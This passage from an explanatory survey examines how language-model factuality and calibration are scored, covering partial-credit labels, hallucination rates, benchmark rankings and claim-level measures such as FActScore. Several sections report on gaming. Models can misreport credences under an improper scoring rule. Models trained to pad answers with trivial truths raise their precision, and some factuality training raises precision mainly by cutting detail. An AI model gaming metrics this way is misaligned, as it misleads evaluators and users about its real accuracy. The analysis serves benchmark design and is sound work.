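Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, also defends a single measure for both kinds of accuracy, but builds it differently. The weights are set only once the truth is known, and the score covers only mutually exclusive answers, such as the four complete descriptions of the weather. This excludes overlapping claims like "hot", so a step in Oddie's proof no longer applies. Mărginean also doubts that Proximity always holds.

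One of the paper's examples shows what the weights are for. Bob is 30, and two people give these credences:

| Age | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Second person | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.26 |

An ordinary Brier score over the five ages is the same for both people, although the first is closer to the truth. The last column, which isn't in the paper, shows that the ranked probability score gives them different scores using equal weights fixed in advance. This suggests that fixed weights can help, although Mărginean argues that they wouldn't, because closeness to the truth can't count until someone knows the truth.

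Waiting also has a price that the paper doesn't mention. For the weather question, Mărginean gives no weight to the two near misses and positive weight to the true answer and its opposite. If those two weights are equal, the loss is proportional to:

(1 − credence in the truth)² + (credence in the opposite)²

Suppose a model's real credences are 0.4 for hot and rainy, 0.3 for hot and dry, 0.2 for cold and rainy and 0.1 for cold and dry. Its expected loss is 0.55 if it reports them honestly, but 0.53 if it moves the 0.1 from "cold and dry" to "hot and rainy". The rule is no longer proper, because misreporting lowers the expected loss. Under these weights, Oddie's certain and hedging forecasters tie, although the paper lists the certain one as strictly better. The tie removes the conflict with Weak Proximity in that case, but only because the weights make the rule improper.

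Giving up propriety to satisfy Weak Proximity seems like the wrong choice for grading models. A developer can train a model against a published score, and if that score is improper, the model learns to misstate its credences. Violating Weak Proximity only means that a hedged answer sometimes scores better than a confident near miss.

Mărginean is more persuasive about distance itself. Two people are asked for the year of the event that Romania's national day celebrates. The correct answer is 1918, but one says 1859 and the other says 1929. The 1929 answer is closer in time, but Wallachia and Moldavia united in 1859, so that answer arguably shows more knowledge. The ranked probability score would rate 1929 as better. It works only where the answers have an order, and using it means assuming that closeness in that order is the kind that matters.

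### When confidence means expected correctness

Calibration researchers face the same mixture of probability and closeness when answers can earn partial credit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues extend the Brier score to such answers in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026). They let z be how correct an answer is, from 0 to 1, and treat the stated confidence c as the model's prediction of z. Each answer's score is (c − z)².

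A model that states 0.5 could be in either of two situations. It may be sure that its answer is half right, in which case z is 0.5 and the score is 0. Or it may think the answer is equally likely to be wholly right or wholly wrong. Then z is 1 or 0, and the score is 0.25 either way. The model has been honest both times, and 0.5 was the best number it could give. In general:

expected score = (c − average z)² + variance of z

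Only the first term depends on the model's prediction. The second depends on how much its answers vary in correctness, so a model whose programs either work or crash will score worse than one whose programs reliably pass half their tests, even if both predict their average results perfectly.

A model may also interpret "confidence" as the probability that its answer is entirely correct. If it assigns probability 1 to the answer being half right, it should report 0, and it scores 0.25 because it answered a different question. Yang and colleagues avoided this by asking explicitly for the expected share.

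The comparison covers two models from the Qwen2.5 family, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. In the IF-multi task, each instruction has three to five checkable constraints, and z is the share of them that the response satisfies. The APPS task consists of programming problems, and z is the share of test cases passed. Each model answered 500 examples per task. The last three columns give the larger model's score minus the smaller one's, multiplied by 100, so a negative number means the larger model did better.

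| Task | Average z, smaller and larger model | All answers | Only items with equal z | Reweighted to the same mix of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-multi | 44.1% and 55.1% | −6.0 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| APPS | 31.7% and 53.2% | −6.3 | +6.7 | +9.8 |

The larger model looks better calibrated on both tasks, but controlling for how correct the answers are reverses the ranking. Yang and colleagues found similar reversals in 265 of 720 comparisons in their main experiments, where answers were simply right or wrong, so partial credit isn't the cause.

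They control for accuracy because higher accuracy alone can improve the score. If two models always give a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 50% of the time and the other 80%, their Brier scores are 0.41 and 0.17, even though they express confidence identically.

The correction can also mislead. Suppose one model gives every answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, and another gives every answer 0.5 and is right 50% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their raw scores are 0.16 and 0.25. Reweighting the first model's answers so that only half are right makes it look overconfident and raises its score to 0.34, which reverses the ranking. A reversal shows that the raw ranking depended on accuracy, but doesn't by itself show that the smaller model is better calibrated.

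### Asking for a distribution

A model can avoid the ambiguity of a stated 0.5 by giving a probability for each degree of correctness. For an instruction with four constraints, it would give the probabilities that its response satisfies none, one, two, three or all of them. The ranked probability score can then grade the whole forecast. The table compares two forecasts that would both become 0.5 if the model had to give one number.

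| Constraints satisfied | (c − z)² for a stated 0.5 | Ranked score for "certainly two" | Ranked score for "none or all, equally likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None, or all four | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |

Each forecast now does better in the situation it describes. A user who needs all four constraints satisfied can also see that the chance is zero in one case and one half in the other.

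For a numerical question, the natural equivalent is a set of probabilities over possible values. A grader could use these to calculate the probability that models A and B, from the start of this section, each assign to values within any given distance of the correct one. Both assign 0.5 to there being exactly eight planets, but A assigns 1 to the number being from seven to nine, while B assigns that only 0.5.

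As with other partial credit, the grader has to fix the levels and weights in advance. The grader also has to rescale the scores before averaging them across questions. A model that is certain of a town's population but wrong by 1,000 people loses 1,000 points, while a model that is certain there are nine planets loses only 1. Without rescaling, a single question about a town could outweigh hundreds about smaller numbers.

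## How the choice of labels changes scores and rankings

Few benchmarks ask a model for a set of probabilities. Usually a grader picks one label from a short list, and a formula turns the label counts into a score. The choice of labels and formula can change which model ranks first, even when the models' answers stay the same.

### Label sets in use

The smallest set of labels has two. For HLE-Diamond, a benchmark of 1,000 hard questions, a language model checks whether each answer equals the gold answer, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* by Artificial Analysis, the testing company where Jackson and colleagues work. A half-right answer has to count as either right or wrong.

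In *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), human graders also used two main groups, sorting 17 models' answers to 827 Arabic questions into hallucinated and non-hallucinated. A hallucination is a false statement that sounds plausible. The graders recorded a "partial hallucination" when an answer addressed the main question but added made-up facts. These answers stay in the non-hallucinated group and so count as successes.

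SimpleQA's third label, "not attempted", separates abstentions from errors. *SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on finding patterns planted in tables of data, instead uses "partial" as its third label. Its reported accuracy counts only correct answers, so a partial answer counts the same as a wrong one. When the agents received some ready-made statistics, accuracy on one family of questions rose from 41.9% to 68.0%. Readers can't tell from those two percentages whether the newly correct answers had been partly right or completely wrong before.

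FACTS Parametric, the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* that tests what models know without searching, uses SimpleQA's three labels and a fourth, "unknown". The grader applies "unknown" when it can't determine whether the response agrees with the gold answer. The FACTS team found that this label made the grader more accurate.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Their grader could choose "correct", "incorrect", "partially" (right, but at a different level of detail) or "other" (no attempt, or impossible to check). They thought any weight for a partial answer would be subjective, so they left "partially" and "other" out of the score:

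score for a question = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Each model answered every question eight times. If two answers were correct, one incorrect and five partial, the score would be 2/3, although only a quarter of the answers were correct. In practice, "partially" and "other" together made up less than 5% of responses, and different ways of handling them hardly changed the results.

| Benchmark | Labels | A partly right answer in the main score |
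|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Correct, incorrect | No label of its own |
| HalluScore | Hallucinated, not hallucinated | Success, if the made-up facts are only additions |
| SimpleQA Verified | Correct, incorrect, not attempted | No label of its own |
| SleuthBench | Correct, partial, incorrect | Same as wrong |
| FACTS Parametric | Correct, incorrect, not attempted, unknown | No label of its own |
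| WikiProfile | Correct, incorrect, partially, other | Left out |
| AA-Omniscience | Correct, partially correct, incorrect, not attempted | Halfway between wrong and correct |

### One set of answers, two winners

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Model B | 45 | 30 | 15 | 10 |

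A knows slightly more exact answers, and B makes far fewer errors. Six ways of scoring them give these results:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy (only correct answers count) | 50 | 45 |
| Half credit for partial answers | 55 | 60 |
| Partial answers and abstentions left out | 55.6 | 75.0 |
| Correct minus incorrect | 10 | 30 |
| F1, partial answers count as wrong | 50.0 | 47.4 |
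| F1, partial answers count as correct | 60.0 | 78.9 |

A wins under strict accuracy and the stricter F1, and B wins under the other four measures. If a partial answer is worth w points, A scores 50 + 10w and B scores 45 + 30w, so B leads when w is above 0.25. Two people who value a partial answer at a fifth and a third of a correct one will therefore rank A and B differently.

Thirty partial answers in 100 is a high rate. WikiProfile's rate is under 5%, so even full credit for partial answers would add less than five points to a model's accuracy. That could still change the order of models with close scores, such as GPT-5 and o3, whose F1-scores on SimpleQA Verified are 0.4 points apart.

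F1 also depends on abstentions. It combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that a model gets right, and the formula simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

For model B with partial answers as wrong, that is 90 / (100 + 90) = 47.4%. A guess adds 1 to the number of attempted questions, but adds 1 to the correct answers only if it is right. A guess therefore improves the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. This means that F1 discourages guessing less in models with lower scores. A model with an F1 of 50% raises its expected F1 by guessing when it is more than 25% sure, while a model with an F1 of 10% needs to be only more than 5% sure.

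Still, F1 rewards caution more than plain accuracy does. On FACTS Parametric, o3 got 57.0% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 55.7%. GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% and o3 on 1.9%, so GPT-5 had the higher F1, 59.7 to 57.6. The FACTS team uses accuracy as its main measure, which puts o3 ahead.

### AA-Omniscience

When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The instructions tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and "not attempted" responses. The three main measures are:

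- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Partial answers (such as "25" for 24.8) and abstentions add 0 to the index, while a wrong answer subtracts a point, so 0 is exactly halfway between wrong and correct. The index is therefore the same as giving half credit for partial answers and abstentions, on a stretched scale. If H is the average score with that half credit, then:

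index = 100 × (2H − 1)

Model A has H = (50 + 5) / 100 = 0.55 and an index of 10. Model B has H = (45 + 15 + 5) / 100 = 0.65 and an index of 30.

Because partial answers and abstentions get the same credit, a model gains nothing by giving a less precise answer instead of abstaining. Suppose a question asks for someone's full date of birth, and a model assigns 95% probability to the year 1961 but has no information about the day. If the grader labels "1961" partially correct, the expected score for giving the year is 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.05, while abstaining scores 0, even though most users would rather have the year.

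The grading instructions also leave the edge of the "partially correct" label unclear. They class "100.2 million" as correct when the gold answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" as partially correct when the gold answer is 28 million dollars, because it gives more detail than the question requires. They class "1.5" as incorrect when the right version number is "1.5.0", although their explanation calls the answer "correct but incomplete". (A separate rule says that version numbers must match exactly.) These distinctions affect the index, because moving an answer from "incorrect" to "partially correct" is worth as much as moving it from "partially correct" to "correct".

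At launch, the most accurate models didn't lead the index. The figures marked ≈ in the table follow from the published ones:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | ≈ 49% | ≈ 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | ≈ 39% | ≈ 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | ≈ 22% | ≈ −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | ≈ 49% | ≈ −10 |

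Claude 4.1 Opus came first of 36 models. Claude 4.5 Haiku finished ahead of GPT-5 with less than half as many correct answers. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. No model came close to doing this, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest that a later version could subtract half a point for each error. GPT-5 would then score about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, reversing their order.

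A model can also rank first despite many errors if it answers enough questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place with an index of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's. About 40% of its answers were therefore wrong, compared with 31% of Claude 4.1 Opus's, but it gave many more correct answers.

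### What the "hallucination rate" leaves out

Leading models had very different hallucination rates in late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 51% in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, at 4% each, on the company's current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a later version of the question set.

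The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 51% therefore doesn't mean that 51% of all its answers were wrong.

For a model that knows a lot, the hallucination rate is much higher than the share of all its answers that are wrong. On the current leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest index, 67 (the company now calls it the "net score"). Subtracting the index from the accuracy shows that about 12% of all its answers were wrong. The hallucination rate divides that 12% by the 21% it didn't get right, which gives about 57%. A model with 30% correct answers and the same 12% wrong would have a rate of only 17%.

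The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 20/50 = 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, and its other responses stay the same, the rate rises to 20/30 = 67%.

A model can also get a low rate by answering few questions correctly and usually abstaining on the rest. In a September 2026 version of the leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, with only about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, and GPT-6 Astra led the index.

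The hallucination rate is still useful because it isolates what a model does when it lacks the right answer, which accuracy can't show. It is also less sensitive to changes in the question set. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell. If a model had answered all the removed questions correctly, its hallucination rate would have stayed the same, because the formula excludes correct answers.

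Reading the rate together with accuracy avoids most of the confusion. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher, so it must have given fewer wrong answers. If accuracy had risen from 56% to 60%, for example, the share of all answers that were wrong would have fallen from about 40% to 20%.

Combining the two into one number is riskier. In version 5.0.1 of its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model with 70 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 10 abstentions earns:

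10 × 0.70 + 5 × (1 − 20/30) = 8.7 points

If it learns the answers to the ten questions on which it abstained, it has 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and it earns:

10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 20/20) = 8.0 points

The model gives more correct answers and the same number of incorrect ones, yet its score falls. Its net score, correct minus incorrect, would rise from 50 to 60. The case is extreme because the model no longer abstains on any question, but it shows why the net score is the safer way to combine right and wrong answers.

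The rate also depends on whether the denominator includes partial answers. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) described the rate as the incorrect share of "incorrect/abstentions", which leaves out partial answers, but the formula includes them. For model B, the description gives 15/25 = 60%, and the formula gives 15/55 = 27%.

Other companies also publish figures they call hallucination rates. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. The gap could come from different questions, a different denominator or both, so comparing two hallucination rates requires checking how each tester calculated them.

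### Rescoring SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues ranked 13 models by F1 in 2025. They also published each model's accuracy and the share of questions it attempted, which is enough to rank the same answers by correct minus incorrect. Incorrect answers are the attempted ones that weren't correct, so:

correct − incorrect = 2 × accuracy − attempted

For Claude Opus 4, that is 2 × 19.2 − 35.5 = 2.9.

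| Model | Accuracy | Attempted | F1 | Rank by F1 | Correct minus incorrect | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 98.9 | 55.6 | 1 | 11.7 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 94.6 | 52.3 | 2 | 7.2 | 2 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 99.3 | 51.9 | 3 | 3.9 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 99.3 | 39.9 | 4 | −19.7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 97.0 | 34.9 | 5 | −28.2 | 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.7 | 96.4 | 33.3 | 6 | −31.0 | 10 |
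| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 35.5 | 28.3 | 7 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 96.9 | 28.2 | 8 | −41.3 | 11 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 40.4 | 24.6 | 9 | −5.8 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 96.5 | 23.4 | 10 | −50.5 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 33.9 | 18.7 | 11 | −8.9 | 6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.2 | 42.2 | 14.4 | 12 | −21.8 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2 | 84.0 | 11.1 | 13 | −63.6 | 13 |

The top three models and the last-place model keep their places. Among the rest, the four models that attempted fewer than half of the questions all move up. Claude Opus 4 rises from seventh to fourth, and Claude Sonnet 4 from eleventh to sixth. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which attempted nearly every question and got most of them wrong, drop three or four places each.

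Claude Opus 4's rank depends heavily on the measure. It ranks ninth by accuracy, seventh by F1, fourth by correct minus incorrect, and second by the share of attempted questions it got right (54.1%). It would rank first with a penalty of more than about 1.3 points per error, but its score would then be negative, so a model that never answered would beat it.

Small gaps in the new ranking, such as the one point between o3 and Claude Opus 4, could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is about three points for a model that answers nearly everything. The 23-point gap between Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 is much larger than that.

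The new ranking also uses answers that the models gave without being told about this penalty. Models told about it might have abstained more, as the models in Kalai and colleagues' tests did. GPT-4.1 could have raised its score from −19.7 to 0 by declining every question.

### Binary or graded labels

The best argument for two labels is that the score has an obvious meaning. An accuracy of 50% means that half of the answers were right, and nobody has to decide how much credit to give a partial answer. Two labels also suit questions where a nearly right answer is no use. For example, a programmer who needs to know which release of a program added a feature can't do much with an answer that could refer to several releases.

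Adding a middle label can make verdicts more consistent, although benchmark designers also worry that it will make them less consistent, because graders have more boundaries to judge. In early tests, Calderon and colleagues found that adding the "partially" label made their grader more stable. One possible reason is that a grader limited to "correct" and "incorrect" may switch between the two on an answer like "25" when the correct value is 24.8, while a middle label fits such answers.

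Graded labels can also show progress that strict scoring hides. GDP.pdf tests models on long professional documents, using 1,275 criteria across 100 tasks. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 31% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. If all the criteria were equally hard and independent, those pass rates would correspond to meeting about 91% and 90% of the criteria. A reader who sees only the 31% might think the model gets most of the work wrong.

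A benchmark can also give partial credit but still give a zero for certain errors. In AutomationBench-AA, agents carry out office tasks in simulated business software. An agent's score on a task is normally the share of objectives it completes, but the score is 0 if the agent does something the task forbids.

Another option is to replace the middle label with two yes-or-no questions. For answers about images, *The FACTS Leaderboard* records whether a response covers the essential facts and, separately, whether it avoids contradicting what is known. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on coverage (68.4%), and GPT-5 mini scored highest on avoiding contradictions (65.1%). When a response had to pass both tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first (46.9%), but its lead over Gemini 3 Pro was less than a point and well within the margin of error. A single "partially correct" label would mix incomplete answers with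 answers that contain mistakes, and users may care much more about one than the other.

Graded labels have a clear practical advantage over binary ones because anyone can merge them later. A reader can calculate every score in the worked example from the four counts for models A and B, but can't recover any of the other scores from "50% correct" and "45% correct" alone.

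## Scoring long answers claim by claim

One label can describe a short answer, but an answer of several paragraphs may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Even a single sentence can mix the two. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports that in biographies ChatGPT wrote in 2023, the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

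Graders of long answers therefore usually score claims instead of answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into short claims.
2. Drop anything that nobody could check, such as advice or opinions.
3. Search for evidence about each remaining claim and judge whether the evidence supports it.
4. Add up the verdicts.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and had human graders check each claim against Wikipedia. They measured factual precision:

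precision = supported claims / all claims in the answer

A system's FActScore is its average precision over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. The graders could also label a claim irrelevant, and judging by the published percentages, irrelevant claims counted against the system. Perplexity AI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and it would have scored about 85% if irrelevant claims had been left out.

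The method assumes that the source settles every claim beyond debate, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes the same three assumptions.

Precision ignores what an answer leaves out, so an answer with one true claim scores 100%. In 2024 Jerry Wei and co-authors added a measure of recall, meaning how much of the expected information an answer contains. Their method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), checks claims with Google Search. Let S be the number of supported claims, T the number of all claims, and K the number of supported claims that earns full recall:

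- precision = S / T
- recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S is 0

Scores depend heavily on the choice of K. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 but 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with K = 64 because it gave fewer facts.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed the second step. It extracts only claims about events or states that outside sources could confirm, whereas SAFE sometimes tried to check statements such as "I am 1000% better". It also sets K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the grader but sets K to the median number of *supported* claims, so its scores aren't directly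 comparable with the original ones.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. When people checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, search results supported 176, contradicted nine, and were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore counts both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a precision of 55% here doesn't mean that 45% of the claims were false.

### Nine truths and a wrong dose

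Suppose someone asks a model about paracetamol and the answer makes ten claims:

- Paracetamol is a medicine.
- Its other name is acetaminophen.
- It relieves pain.
- It lowers fever.
- It comes in tablets.
- It also comes as a syrup.
- Pharmacies sell it.
- Adults take it.
- Children take it too.
- An adult can safely take up to 40 grams a day.

The first nine are true. The last is dangerously false, because the usual limit for adults is 4 grams a day and 40 grams could kill someone. The answer's precision is 0.9, and so is its F1@K with K = 10. An answer that gave the correct dose but the wrong year for the drug's launch could get the same score.

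The 90% is the share of claims that are true, not a degree of truth, since each claim got a yes-or-no verdict. Min and colleagues chose small claims partly to avoid "partially supported" labels, which they thought were subjective. The answer as a whole is false because some of its claims are false, as with the book in the preface paradox.

### Where one claim ends

Like Romero's score for scientific descriptions, precision also depends on how the grader divides the text. Suppose an answer says, "Paracetamol is a medicine that relieves pain and lowers fever. Adults can take up to 40 grams a day." The second sentence is false. If the grader counts each sentence as one claim, precision is 1/2. If the grader splits the first sentence into three claims, precision is 3/4.

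Dividing a false sentence can raise the score too. VeriScore keeps an event and its details together, as in "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California". If a model writes 1995 instead, VeriScore should count one unsupported claim and give the sentence 0%. A grader who checks the founder, the year and the place separately would give it 67%.

Researchers don't agree on how small a claim should be. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the question contentious and settles on "an indivisible minimal fact". But splitting text into the smallest possible pieces can produce several claims from one fact. Song and colleagues found that SAFE derived four claims from a statement about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the last claim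 is true, the other three must be too, so one fact earns four points. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore changes with the splitting method, and warned that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the method splits claims better.

Splitting an answer into too few claims can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that graders sometimes accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them.

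The splitting rules can change the answer's meaning. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instructs a model to split sentences that join facts with "and" or "or". This works for "and", but splitting the true sentence "Obama was born in Hawaii or Kansas" would produce the false claim that Obama was born in Kansas. The instructions also tell the model to extract the factual association from hedged statements, which can remove a "may be" before anyone checks the claim.

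Claims can also lose their context. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted. Only one misrepresented the original answer, but 13 made no sense on their own. The problem is worse when people share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines facts about different men called Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports each fact separately, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, although it misinforms anyone who reads it as about one man.

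### Padding with easy truths

Padding raises precision as easily as it raises Romero's unweighted average. Adding another ten obvious truths to the paracetamol answer raises its precision from 9/10 to 19/20, or 95%, even though the dose is still wrong. Including recall, which was meant to reward useful detail, makes the effect of padding even larger. With K = 20, the same additions raise F1@K from 0.60 to 0.95.

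In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to write obvious or repetitive text. These models could reach a precision above 80% without providing any substantial knowledge. A biography of Joe Biden could score 100% by saying ten times that he is human.

Their remedy is to select claims before checking them. The selected claims must not follow from one another, which removes repetition, and together they should be as informative as possible. Each claim's informativeness is:

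weight = −log(probability of the claim, given some obvious facts)

For a biography, the obvious facts might be that the person exists and breathes. A claim that is certain given these facts has a weight of 0, while a claim with a probability of 0.01 given them has a weight of 4.6. The weight measures how surprising a claim is, not how much it matters. For example, the name of the chemist who first made paracetamol is hard to guess, but the dose matters more to a patient.

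### What happens when the key fact is wrong

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual measures detect an error in the most important claim. They took 6,733 queries from six datasets and had GPT-4o answer each in a paragraph. GPT-4o then made two altered versions of every answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece falsified. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the original answer gives Apache, one altered version omits the sentence that names the tribe, and the other gives Sioux. They called the dataset VITALERRORS.

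They compared FActScore and an ordinary recall measure with versions that count only claims or facts a model labelled "vital" to the query. The table gives the results, in percent, for queries with a single answer.

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall of all reference facts | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
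| Recall of vital reference facts | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with any vital claim unsupported | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |

Removing the answer to the question barely changed FActScore, and making it false lowered the score by only six points. A more careful grader wouldn't have helped much, because the original answers contained about 22 claims on average. Making one true claim false therefore lowers precision by only about 1/22, or 4.5 points.

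The measure in the last row is the best at catching falsified answers, but it also flags 45% of the originals, though some of those may contain real errors. It works less well for open-ended requests such as biographies, where the average answer has 11 vital claims and therefore 11 chances to fail. For these requests, it flags 74% of the falsified answers and 53% of the originals. Some falsified answers were also inconsistent. The one that calls Geronimo a Sioux still mentions the Chiricahua Apache later in the same sentence, so a grader could find support for part of it.

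### Listing what a complete answer needs

Measuring recall without K requires listing the facts that a good answer should contain. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is and how to prepare it. The benchmark, GAMUT, has about 15 checks per question.

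Some checks allow for good answers that can differ. If a question asks which dishes use an ingredient, one check might require any two from a list of seven. Another might require the steps of a process in the right order.

Each check belongs to one of three tiers: critical, valuable or context. The grader decides whether the answer meets a check (M), partly meets it (P), omits it (O) or contradicts it (C), and counts each verdict:

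tier score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + O + 2C)

GAMUT score = 0.6 × critical + 0.3 × valuable + 0.1 × context

Suppose each tier has two checks for the paracetamol answer. The critical checks are what the drug does and the maximum dose. The valuable checks are the time between doses and a warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol, and the answer omits both. The context checks are the drug's other name and its forms, and the answer includes both. The table shows how the answer scores if the maximum dose it gives is wrong, missing or right, with GAMUT's weights and with equal weights.

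| Dose | Critical tier | GAMUT weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | (1 − 2) / (1 + 2) = −0.33 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| Missing | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Right | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

A wrong dose now costs far more than a missing one, and the answer that had 90% precision scores below zero.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, with 58.7%. It omitted 29.2% of the checks and contradicted only 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest checks (2.6%) but omitted 38.6% and came third with 53.1%. Some omissions occurred because the models didn't recognise the object in the photograph. When the question named the object, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%.

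Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and checks, which people then revised, and three of the top four models are Geminis. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the models identically when it graded the answers, but that doesn't test whether the checks themselves favour facts that a Gemini model would mention. GAMUT also has the opposite weakness to precision, because it doesn't penalise a false claim about something that isn't on the list. A benchmark needs both measures to catch omissions as well as false claims.

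### Higher precision with less detail

Developers also use these measures to train models, which can reward models for exploiting the measures' weaknesses. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of five training methods whose inventors had reported gains in factuality, and could not fully reproduce any of them. When they applied all five methods to the same small Llama model, almost none of the apparent gains were statistically significant.

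The table shows four cases in which precision rose. The results for FactGRPO and FAITH come from versions the team retrained. The last row uses the model released with *FactAlign* (2024).

| Method and test | Precision before and after | Supported claims per answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO, biographies | 35.8% and 36.9% | 12.1 and 10.9 |
| FactGRPO, general instructions | 61.9% and 64.7% | 20.0 and 18.1 |
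| FAITH, biographies | 35.1% and 37.4% | 12.0 and 0.4 |
| FactAlign, descriptions of objects | 67.5% and 73.0% | 30.5 and 32.4 |

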